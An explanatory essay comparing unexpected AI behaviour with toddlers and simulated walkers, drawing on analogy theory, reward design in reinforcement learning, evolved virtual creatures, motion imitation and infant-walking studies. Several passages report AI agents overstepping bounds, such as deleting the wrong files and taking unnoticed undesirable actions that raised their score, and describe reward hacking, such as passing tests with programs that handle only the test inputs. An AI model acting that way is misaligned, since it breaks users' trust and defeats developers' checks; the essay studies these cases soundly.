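# Comparing unexpected AI behaviour to child development and to learning to walk

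## What the two comparisons say, and how an analogy is tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples or by trial and error sometimes do things their makers neither asked for nor expected. Engineers, journalists and philosophers often explain such behaviour by comparing it with something more familiar. Two comparisons are especially common. One is with a young child who uses a newly learned skill in a way that startles adults. The other is with a simulated body that learns to walk inside a computer and ends up moving in a way no person would choose. Both are analogies, which use a familiar case (the source case) to explain another (the target case). How much they explain depends on whether the behaviour arose in a similar way in both cases.

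### The toddler and the walker

*AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* (2026), a Northeastern University article about misbehaving AI agents, describes a toddler who is asked by a parent to tidy up and, wanting to help, stuffs the tax papers into the bin. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text) with added software that lets it run programs, open files and send messages. Aanjhan Ranganathan, a computer scientist at the university, likened the agents' behaviour to a child's confusion about rules and boundaries. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objected that a human who did what the agents did would have committed felonies.

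Many people have made the comparison with less at stake. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist, wrote in 2024 that his three-year-old and Meta's language model Llama 3 seemed "separated at birth" because both needed thousands of examples and both made things up. The journalist Elizabeth Spiers wrote in the *New York Times* that AI reminded her of her eight-year-old son and needed parenting. The essay *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee* discusses her article. The essayist, who evaluates language models for a living, admits to using the same comparison at work, recalls doubts about how one model would behave after its launch, and compares the situation to taking an unruly child to dinner at a friend's house.

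In the walker comparison, programmers build a figure with jointed limbs in a simulated world and reward it for moving forward. At first it flails, but after many attempts it lurches across the ground. This earns the reward because the programmers measured forward movement, not whether it looked like walking. *Learning to run* describes a similar set-up for a simulated runner called Stephen, with random first actions and a reward for every metre travelled.

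Writers compare AI walkers with living things but disagree about which ones. Inverse's *AI is getting more life-like by copying a trick from human children* reports that a researcher named Li likened the training of Cassie, a two-legged robot, to a child learning to walk or crawl. Hackaday's *AI Learns To Walk In 3D Training Grounds* (2023) says that a simulated figure called Albert needed specific guidance to walk upright, which humans tend to work out innately. Stephen's developers contrasted his few days of practice with the few billion years that carbon-based life took. A baby's practice and a species' evolution are very different processes, so a walker that resembles one need not resemble the other.

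### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) used both source cases but treated them separately. His paper introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and in the last section he considered how to write a program good enough to play it. He estimated that writing out an adult mind by hand might take sixty workers fifty years, and suggested building a "child machine" and educating it instead. He attributed the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and other experience. He hoped that the state at birth would be simple enough to program, like a new notebook with few instructions and many blank sheets.

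Turing compared evolution to an experimenter trying one child machine, judging how well it learns, and then trying another. He matched the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Education begins only once a particular machine exists.

Turing defines reward and punishment without referring to feelings. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to. He points out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A yes-or-no signal at best halves the remaining possibilities, so picking one word out of 1,024 takes ten signals. A child who had to find a whole poem this way, with a blow for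 every "no", would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as orders in a symbolic language.

He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine but still be able to predict some of its behaviour. People who compare an AI system to a toddler are in much the same position, because they can see what the system did but not the rule that produced it.

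### How training changes a system

The policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action or word. It is stored in a network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. In a simulated walker, the policy turns the position of the body into movements of the limbs, and in a language model it turns the text so far into a choice of next word.

Reward is the number that a training process assigns to behaviour and is designed to increase. If that number is metres travelled, a graceful stride and a clumsy lurch that cover the same distance get the same reward.

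Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when higher reward followed it. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the cycle for a language-model agent: the model receives a task and proposes actions, a formula scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose a walker rewarded for distance falls forward and gains two metres on one attempt, then takes a careful half-metre step on another. Training makes the fall more likely, and later attempts build on it.

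Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. The text supplies the right answer for every prediction, which gives the model far more to learn from than being told only whether it was right. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, but it has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

In post-training, the later stages of training, developers use chosen examples and reinforcement learning to turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Some of the "parenting" described in *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee* is post-training, in which the essayist's team selected good responses and trained the model to imitate them.

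Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned in and those it now meets. The same essay quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell on self-driving cars that cannot handle a situation only slightly unlike their training. Lili Su, also at Northeastern University, made the related point that if developers leave edge cases out of training, the system can fail to learn where an important boundary lies. Developers can reduce the problem by training on more varied situations. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, put several simulated bodies on varied, difficult terrain and rewarded them simply for forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn as the ground required, and the variety made their behaviour more robust across a suite of tasks.

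### How an analogy supports a conclusion

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments of this type in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out Reid's argument this way, with Earth as the source and Mars as the target. The known similarities are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out for the target. The economist John Maynard Keynes had used these terms earlier, in 1921. Any prediction has to come from the neutral analogy, because the positive and negative analogies contain only what is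 already known.

Counting likenesses is not a good test of an analogy. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too. Hesse required a causal connection, within the source, between the known likenesses and the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She also held that an analogy fails once an essential part of the cause is found to be missing from the target. Physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and on Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

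In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness in relations, whether or not the things related look alike. Water in a pipe looks little like current in a wire, yet people reason about one from the other. However, people tend to recall a matching case more often when it is also similar on the surface. Gentner reports a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave people a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked for a persuasive analogy. The film was used by 70% of people when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, and by 30% when it did not. A system that chats fluently and makes odd mistakes resembles a toddler on the surface. This may be much of the reason that people think of toddlers, but we can learn nothing about training from the resemblance.

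Shared relations can mislead as well. For example, someone might argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but it is a less promising place for life because cold works against life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Bartha addresses this problem with two requirements. The arguer must state a clear connection, in the source, between the known similarity and the predicted one. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. For example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a fixed surface area. Bartha would list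 what the proof about rectangles relies on and check whether anything on the list is known to lack a counterpart in three dimensions.

### "The model is like a toddler"

The table below uses Hesse's columns to set out roughly the comparison "the model is like a toddler", where the model is a large language model already in use. The last row describes a hypothetical toddler who, after one explanation about the tax papers, leaves the bank letters alone too.

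| Toddler | Language model | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes confident mistakes: Konwinski's daughter skipped 13 for months while learning to count | Makes confident mistakes | Positive |
| Sometimes needs one example, sometimes dozens | Needs extraordinary amounts of data | Negative |
| Goes on learning all day | Has fixed weights once in use | Negative |
| One explanation also protects the bank letters | Not known | Neutral |

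The two differences in the model's column come from *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, who calls models "literally frozen in deployment" and says they learn only superficially after training.

Bartha's first demand is already a problem for predicting whether one correction to the model will carry over as the toddler's did, because the prediction depends on why the toddler binned the papers. She may have been copying adults she had seen throw away loose paper, in which case she will bin any loose sheet and spare whatever is in a folder. She may have earned praise for a clear floor, and would have been just as happy to push the papers under the sofa. Or she may have understood the aim but not known what a tax paper was, and then one explanation may be enough. All three accounts fit what she did, but they lead to different expectations about what she will do with the bank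 letters.

An agent's deletion of the wrong files could have equally varied causes. Its pretraining text may have included many examples of people clearing out old folders. Post-training may have rewarded it for the number of files it removed. The user may simply have left out which files mattered. Whatever the cause, a correction affects a model differently from a child. A correction typed into a conversation becomes part of the text the policy uses to pick the next word, so it may well help in that conversation. But it does not change the weights, and a new conversation starts without it unless other software has saved it. Developers who want to change the policy have to train it again. The essayist who evaluates models likewise complains that scolding does not work and that the team has to collect data for instructions a child would find obvious.

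If the comparison to a child doesn't specify a learning process, it can be used to support almost any lesson. Spiers concluded that AI needs socialising. Ranganathan advised giving explicit instructions and then checking, as a parent checks whether the dishes are really in the sink. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, take up Turing's child machine and argue that humans should gradually reduce their control over a developing AI, as parents do with a child. All three approaches are sensible with children, but the comparison gives no way to choose among them for an AI system.

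The bare comparison is good enough for one narrow purpose, which is to rebut the claim that a harmful act must come from malice. A toddler can cause harm without malice, and that counterexample doesn't require a theory of learning. But the comparison doesn't show what produced the harm in the AI system. Dooms addresses that question without comparing the system to a child. In the 2026 incident she discusses, OpenAI's agents could take undesirable actions that went unnoticed and raised their score.

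The walker has an advantage here because a proper account of it includes the connection between the reward and the behaviour. Training rewarded the walker for covering ground, regardless of how its gait looked. Applying this to a language model requires showing that a reward in its training also left out something its developers cared about. If the behaviour came from pretraining, which works by predicting text, that connection is missing and the walker is the wrong source case.

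### Three questions for any comparison

An account of what the learner learned should state a rule, such as "loose paper goes in the bin" or "fall forward and catch yourself", because a description of the one surprising event is consistent with too many different rules.

One way to test an analogy between two learners is to check what signal changed each of them. A child may respond to praise, an adult's example or an explanation. A simulated walker gets a numerical score. A language model learns from the next word of a text in pretraining, and later from chosen examples or a reward. A child copying her parents and a model maximising a score are therefore learning through different processes, even if the results look alike.

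We can test an analogy by changing the situation, for example by putting the tax papers in a folder, tilting the ground under the walker, or moving the agent from a practice mailbox to a real one. A rule and a signal together imply what the learner should do next, and we can check whether that happens.

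## How a simulated body learns to walk, and why its gait looks odd

The walker is easier to check than the toddler because programmers write its reward as a formula. We can work out which movements should score well and compare them with how the body moves.

### The training loop

A simulated walker has motors at its joints, and the simulator calculates gravity, friction and collisions. One common test body is the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, which comes with free software for reinforcement learning. At each step, its policy receives 348 numbers, including the angles of the joints, the speeds of the body parts and the forces acting on them. The policy returns 17 numbers, which set how hard each motor twists and in which direction. The simulator then advances 0.015 seconds, the reward formula scores the step, and the cycle repeats. One attempt, or episode, lasts at most 1,000 steps (15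 seconds). By default, it ends early if the centre of the torso drops below one metre.

A walker flails at first because its weights start out random. Its attempts differ because the policy gives a range of likely movements for each joint and picks one at random. Training works by comparing these attempts, so they need to differ.

For each action, the training program adds up the reward that followed it. This total is the action's return. A second network learns to estimate the return that is normal for each position of the body. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, base the update on the difference between the two:

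A = R − V

Here R is the return and V is the estimate. The update makes the action more likely in that position if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The changes are small, and training needs a great many of them. The walking policy in *DeepMimic* took about 61 million steps at 30 steps a second, or more than three weeks of simulated time.

The return doesn't show which actions raised or lowered it. A good first step followed by a stumble gets a low return because of the stumble. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and the method deals with it mostly by averaging over many attempts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, gives credit assignment as a reason for ending an episode when the body falls. Otherwise, random thrashing on the ground would lower the estimated value of the good steps before it.

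### The reward, and a worked example

The usual reward for walking has three terms:

r = (bonus for staying upright) + (forward speed) − (cost of effort)

*REvolve* (2024) gives a reward of this form for a humanoid. With the default settings of the Farama Foundation body, each time step spent upright earns 5, plus 1.25 times the forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. Hard impacts also subtract a very small amount.

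The speed term rewards travelling. The upright bonus discourages falling, because a fall ends the episode and loses all later bonuses. The bonus also helps keep the reward for each time step above zero. If that reward is negative, stopping early gives the highest total, and *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that training then tends to produce a policy that ends its own episodes. The effort term discourages thrashing, and because it squares the commands, it penalises one violent twist more than several gentle ones. But it also favours keeping still. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide to setting up such bodies, recommends leaving the effort term out at first and raising its weight as needed.

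In an invented example, the bonus is 1, effort doesn't count, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Standing still earns 1 per step, or 1,000. A forward lunge at speed 3 earns 4 per step but ends in a fall after 50 steps, for a total of 200. A gait at speed 2 that lasts the whole episode earns 3 per step, or 3,000.

Walking is the best of the three, but training can easily get stuck before reaching it. A policy that has learned to stand has an expected return of 1,000. Now and then, random variation produces a step. If a clumsy walk at speed 1 ends in a fall after 300 steps, it earns 600, which is 400 less than expected, so the update makes stepping less likely. Even at speed 2, the body has to stay up for 334 steps to beat standing. The standing policy is at a local optimum, where most small changes reduce the reward even though a large change would triple it.

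The policy can progress from standing still to a slow shuffle that never falls, which earns slightly more reward. Training can then improve the shuffle gradually. The final gait may still resemble the shuffle in some ways, because each update only had to improve on the previous policy.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports a real version of this problem. The researchers trained a two-legged walker with upright bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and a bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Values that were too small led to falling forward, and values that were too large led to standing still. The same three bonuses in the invented example show why:

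| Bonus per step | Standing still | Lunge and fall | Gait at speed 2 | Steps at speed 2 needed to beat standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 334 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 400 | 7,000 | 715 |

With no bonus for staying up, lunging earns more than standing, so training reinforces lunging. With a bonus of 5, standing earns more than two-thirds of what walking does, and a body still learning to walk has to stay up for most of the episode to earn more than it would by standing. No single bonus works for every simulated body, and published rewards vary widely. Heess and colleagues gave their humanoid 0.02 per step for staying up, about a hundredth of what it could earn by moving at two metres per second.

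Any gait at speed 2 earns the 3,000 points, including a relaxed human walk, a sideways gallop or a hop with one arm in the air. Adding the effort term would also score gaits by how hard the motors work, but that is only loosely related to how a gait looks. Which gait appears depends on what the random attempts happened to produce and which small improvements were available from there.

### Creatures that moved by falling over

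People ran into this problem long before today's methods existed. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks. His program tested a population of creatures, copied the best performers with random changes, and repeated the process. The changes affected both the creatures' bodies and the networks that controlled them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Sims selected simulated creatures for their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. A tall body starts with stored energy that a fall turns into speed, and some creatures somersaulted to keep moving for longer. This is the lunge from the worked example, in a setting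 with no penalty for falling. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before he began measuring. His page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video of outtakes, which he describes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started out lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. It kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot high into the air, which beat the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. The second measure was stricter than the first, but creatures could still score well on it without jumping.

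Some oddities came from errors in the simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a program that calculated movement less often for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny bodies whose lowest cells sank into the ground between calculations. The program pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Here the simulated physics needed correcting, whereas Sims's and Krcah's creatures obeyed the physics and revealed a fault in how their performance was measured.

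Lehman and colleagues gathered these stories through mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, told by the people involved. Since they picked the stories for being surprising, we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. But it shows that many experienced researchers, working separately, wrote measures that failed to capture what they wanted.

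### Runners with flailing arms

In their 2017 experiments on varied terrain, Heess and colleagues capped the humanoid's reward for speed, usually at four metres per second, and made small deductions for effort and for straying from the middle of the track. The reward formula had no term for arm movement or posture. They described some of the results as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Peng and colleagues cited this work when they listed needless upper-body movement, peculiar gaits and unrealistic posture as typical faults of such controllers.

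When Heess's team repeated the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, their simpler bodies learned much the same gait each time, but the humanoid's gaits varied a great deal. The team thought this was largely because the humanoid's many joints gave it more ways to satisfy the reward and more local optima to get stuck in. In some runs the humanoid also learned more slowly or ended with less reward, which suggests that it had got stuck. In other runs the gaits differed but performance did not, so these gaits were probably equally good solutions, like the many gaits that earn 3,000 in the worked example.

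Albert, the figure in the Hackaday article, first crossed the floor by doing the worm. He got upright with guidance that encouraged him, among other things, to alternate his feet and keep his body up.

The rule for ending an episode can also influence the gait. *AI Finds A Way* describes how Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the usual height limit from a humanoid task and searched for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact. They found a way for the humanoid to travel without using its feet. The height limit, which is usually there to save computing time, had ruled such gaits out.

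### What makes a gait look natural

The most direct remedy is to add terms to the reward, such as penalties for effort and hard impacts. These reduce flailing, but Peng and colleagues judged that they take a lot of human insight to design and often bring only modest improvements.

A symmetry term discourages limping and lopsided gaits. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model* (2024) describes how to calculate one. The training program records what the policy does in some position, then gives it the mirror image of that position and applies a penalty if the second response isn't the mirror image of the first. The legs can still take turns, because the rule only requires the left leg to do in one situation what the right leg does in the mirrored one. *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) reports that without such a term, the gaits were usually asymmetric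 and training was noticeably slower.

A more realistic body can also make a simulated gait look more natural. A simulated motor can apply force in either direction almost instantly, while a muscle can only pull and needs time to build up force. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023) reports natural, energy-efficient walking in human models driven by simulated muscles, without recorded movement to copy. Saving energy seems to favour a human-like gait when the body is human-like. Most robots have motors, however, and *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) still describes natural walking without recorded human movement as an open challenge.

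The most successful remedy has been to show the learner what a person does. Peng and colleagues used motion capture, which records the movements of an actor's body, in clips between half a second and five seconds long. They gave imitation a weight of 0.7 and the task a weight of 0.3:

r = 0.7 × (match with the recording) + 0.3 × (success at the task)

The imitation score measures how closely the simulated body matches a recording in its joint angles, joint speeds, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass. Joint angles make up 65% of the score. The joint-angle part is 1 for a perfect match and drops as the errors grow, falling to about 0.61 if a single joint is off by half a radian (about 29 degrees). When nothing disturbed the simulated bodies, their movements were nearly indistinguishable from the recordings.

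The team then removed one half of the reward at a time. In one task the figure had to hit a target with a ball, using a recorded baseball pitch as its model. With both halves it hit the target in 75% of trials. With imitation alone it copied the pitch but hit the target only 5% of the time. With the task reward alone it succeeded 93% of the time, but it ran at the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. The reward measured how close the ball got to the target, so running scored well. Similarly, a boat-racing agent circled for points when its designers wanted it to finish the race.

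Imitation made the throwing figure look right but somewhat less accurate. In a kicking task, it improved accuracy as well as appearance. The figure hit the target in 99% of trials when rewarded for both imitation and the task, 55% when rewarded for the task alone, and 19% when rewarded for imitation alone. A spinning kick is hard to discover by accident, which may be why the recording helped so much. The team also started episodes at random points in the recording, so the figure practised the middle of a backflip long before it could get there unaided. When every episode started from the same pose, the figure never learned the full flip and made a small backward hop instead.

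### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Engineers who build humanoid robots now rely heavily on recorded human movement. *NaviGait* (2025) explains that simple goals such as "go forward" tend to produce behaviour that may be unsafe or unattractive, and that imitation avoids much of the work of tuning a complicated reward. *HAIC* (2026) also reports that imitation gives natural, robust control with much less reward design by hand. A recording specifies many details of movement that nobody would think to write into a formula.

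*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) tested a humanoid robot with some of its reference movements removed. Without a reference for standing, the robot almost jumped as it started to walk. Without a reference gait calculated from a model, it took rapid, inefficient steps and didn't lift its legs properly. The researchers concluded that reward terms alone were not enough to produce proper foot movements. That may not hold for all robots, since *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* cites earlier work in which reward design and a gradual training schedule produced symmetric two-legged walking.

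Collections of recorded movement have grown much larger since *DeepMimic*, which learned each skill from a few seconds of recording. *SONIC* (2025) released 142,220 motion sequences from 522 actors, which were only part of its data. *CyboRacket* (2026), a paper on robots that play racket sports, describes a system that was trained on 100 million frames and can follow many kinds of human movement. But a system of this kind doesn't choose its movements. Someone or something else has to supply them, and it can't return a ball unless other software watches the ball and predicts its path.

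Copying limb positions also doesn't guarantee that a movement keeps its character. *Beyond Kinematic Tracking* (2026) adds a correction to a motion tracker to preserve expressive qualities, using cues such as the size of a gesture, its energy and how far the body leans. According to *MoViC* (2026), human-like control of the whole body is still difficult on full-sized robots.

### The same task on different ground

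In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) showed that the choice of gait matters for more than appearance once the ground changes. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation, on flat ground only. Its policy received the desired speed and eight numbers describing how to move, including the timing of the feet, the height of the body and how high to lift each foot. One policy could therefore walk in many ways, and a person could choose between them by remote control.

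A robot can walk across flat ground at a required speed in different ways. It can crouch with its body low, or stomp with its body high and its feet swinging well clear of the ground. The crouching robot can pass under an obstacle but can't climb stairs, while the stomping robot can climb stairs but can't pass under the obstacle.

The researchers then tested several gaits in simulation on randomly placed platforms up to 16 centimetres high. In a trot, diagonal pairs of feet land together, and in a pace, the two feet on the same side land together. In a bound, the front pair and the back pair take turns, and in a pronk, all four feet land at once. They also trained a comparison policy with no instructions about gait. In the table, survival is the share of a ten-second episode that the robot completed, and speed score is the share of the maximum reward for moving at the requested speed.

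| Gait | Survival, flat | Survival, platforms | Speed score, flat | Speed score, platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Pronk | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Pace | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Bound | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| No gait specified | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Every gait had a perfect survival score on flat ground, so that score could not predict which would last longest on the platforms. Speed scores weren't a reliable guide either, since the policy with no specified gait had the best score on flat ground but the pronk had the best on the platforms. The gaps are modest, and the averages come from only three training runs.

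The differences were greater with the real robot. On slippery ground it could sprint with quick steps but not with slow ones, while on stairs it needed slow steps and a high foot swing. When someone shoved it, it stayed upright with a wide stance but not with the gait that had worked for sprinting. It could also lower its body and crawl under a bar 22 centimetres off the ground. Margolis and Agrawal say the comparison policy couldn't do this because it had learned only one body height in training, where the ground was flat and the height made no difference.

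### What carries over to language models

The main lesson for language models is that a reward can leave much of their behaviour undetermined. Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Two versions of the model may pass equally many, one by writing general solutions and the other by writing programs that handle only the kinds of input in the tests. Both get the same score, just as the robot could survive on flat ground with either a trot or a bound. They will behave differently when a user supplies a new kind of input, which is a distribution shift like the robot's first platform. Developers need to test the model on new kinds of input to find out which version they have.

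But the comparison fails at the starting point, because a walker trained without recordings of people walking starts from random movement. *A Robotic Leg, Born Without Prior Knowledge, Learns to Walk* (Harrison and Blumenthal, 2019) describes a physical example, a tendon-driven leg that moved at random for five minutes before it learned to walk. Its makers called this "motor babbling" and compared it to the way babies learn, although infant walking involves much more. Each leg developed its own gait, and the lab's head spoke of a "dainty walker" and a "lazy walker". Such a gait looks strange because nothing in the training came from a person walking.

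A language model, by contrast, has learned to imitate human writing before developers apply any reward, and its sentences look human for much the same reason that the *DeepMimic* figures' movements do. But writing that looks human doesn't show that the model is doing the task. Similarly, the figure that only imitated a pitcher had good form but missed the target 95% of the time.

A closer match is a robot that learns first from recorded human movement and then from a particular task. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) follows this order, with broad training on human movement and then quick adjustment to unfamiliar movements. Even so, the robot's imitation differs from a language model's. A recording of a person walking shows where the limbs went but not which motor forces would put a robot's limbs there, so the robot has to find the forces by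 trial and error. When Peng and colleagues transferred a running policy from their 45-kilogram humanoid to a simulated 170-kilogram robot, the policy scored 0.013 out of 1. A new policy, trained for the heavier body on the same recording, scored 0.846. Written text contains the words a language model has to produce, so pretraining can teach it to imitate people without trial and error.

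## How infants learn to walk, and what they must learn again

Psychologists have filmed babies at play, and the babies practise very differently from most of the simulated walkers described so far. Those walkers practised moving forward, and a fall ended the attempt. People who compare them with babies assume that the two practise in roughly the same way.

### Steps and falls

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, studies how infants learn to move. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph, Cole and colleagues recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports that they recorded more than 130 infants in a playroom and 15 more at home, from expert crawlers to toddlers who had been walking for months. The videos lasted 15 to 60 minutes, according to Asian News International's *Babies learn to walk after dozens of falls per day*,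 and the researchers used them to count steps and measure how long the infants spent moving.

The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's figures of 14,208 steps and 102 falls a day are the hourly averages multiplied by six.

Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, used these recordings to ask why infants who crawl well give it up in order to walk badly. They compared experienced crawlers and new walkers, all 12 months old:

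| Per hour of play | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in motion | 20% | 33% |
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |

New walkers fall nearly twice as often per hour as crawlers, but they also move much more. On average, the walkers fall once every 46 steps and the crawlers once every 37, so the walkers don't fall more for the distance they cover.

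The falls seem to matter little. *Walking and Falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes infants' errors as frequent but trivial. A simulated humanoid loses so much reward by falling that it can get stuck standing still. This is less likely to happen to a baby, who loses almost nothing by falling.

### Walking without a destination

The reward for a simulated walker usually includes its forward speed. Infants don't seem to need a similar reward, such as the satisfaction of reaching a toy, to get them moving. In *It's the journey, not the destination*, the psychologist Justine Hoch and her colleagues put some 15-month-olds in a room filled with toys that encourage movement, such as a stroller and a ball, and others in a room with no toys. Caregivers were present but didn't interact with the infants. Most bouts of walking in the first room involved toys, yet the infants in the room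 without toys moved just as much.

Hoch's team found that infants most often stopped walking in the middle of the floor, and that many of their encounters with objects began when they were already moving. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018) report in *Development (of Walking)* that 73% of infants' paths curve and that between 30% and 50% of bouts of walking last only one to three steps.

Other researchers see more purpose in infants' walking. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors* followed infants from sitting to walking and found that they directed more of their behaviour at targets as they became mobile. The two findings are compatible, because an infant can make more trips to toys every month and still walk a lot without a destination. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that 13-month-old walkers went to distant objects 12 times an hour, while crawlers of the same age did so four times.

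A reward for forward speed is therefore a poor model of what drives infants. It would give a very low score to a curved path with a stop every few steps, so training would tend to straighten the path. Infants' steps become more regular with practice, but their paths stay winding for many months. A reward for reaching a destination doesn't fit well either, since infants walk as much when they have nowhere to go. They may still find something rewarding in walking, such as the movement itself or the changing view. Crawlers see mostly floor, while walkers can see the whole room. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda think such immediate benefits keep infants walking once they have started, but say nobody knows what prompts the first step.

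### Robots that trained on infants' paths

Infants' wandering might be useful practice or just noise. Researchers can't make one group of babies walk only in straight lines to find out, so Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, used simulated soccer robots. They filmed 90 infants for 20 minutes each and mapped every step. They then joined four minutes of walking from each of 15 infants into a one-hour course, which a robot had to follow step by step, stopping wherever the infant had stopped. Other robots trained on straight lines, circles or squares.

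The robots already had a walking program with more than 40 adjustable settings. Training tuned 25 of them. Training rewarded a robot for distance travelled towards each target, with a bonus for arriving early and penalties for falling or overshooting a stop. Each team had 11 identically trained players and played every other team 1,000 times. Skills such as kicking were the same for all teams.

| Training paths | Wins | Ties | Losses |
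|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| No training | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

Practice time, rather than variety, could explain this result, because the infant course lasted an hour and the straight-line course only 90 seconds. A second tournament dealt with most of that problem. The researchers sorted the other 75 infants into five groups of 15, according to how much their paths varied in shape, direction of step, number of steps and number of stops, and built a course from each group in the same way. The team whose course was fairly varied in all four respects won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54. A team trained on straight lines never beat any of the five.

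This experiment is rare in directly connecting infants with simulated walkers, and it supports the fairly narrow conclusion that varied paths are good preparation for a game full of turns and stops. But the robots didn't learn the way infants do. The experiment used infants' paths without reproducing what made the infants take them. The robots also began with a working gait and were rewarded for reaching targets, and Hoch's work casts doubt on whether that goal motivates infants.

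### The slope, the gap and the drop-off

Practice teaches infants how to move and how to judge what they can do. In a 1997 study, Adolph followed infants from their first weeks of crawling until some weeks after they began to walk. She tested them repeatedly on a walkway that could tilt up to 36 degrees, with an experimenter beside them to catch them.

*Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) describes how new crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes that were far too steep for them. Over the following weeks their judgement improved, until they crawled down the safe slopes and slid down or avoided the risky ones. When the same infants began to walk, they tried to walk down slopes they had recently refused to crawl down. When experimenters switched them between postures on a 36-degree slope, the infants avoided it on hands and knees but fell when upright. Their judgement improved again over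 weeks of walking, but no faster than it had with crawling.

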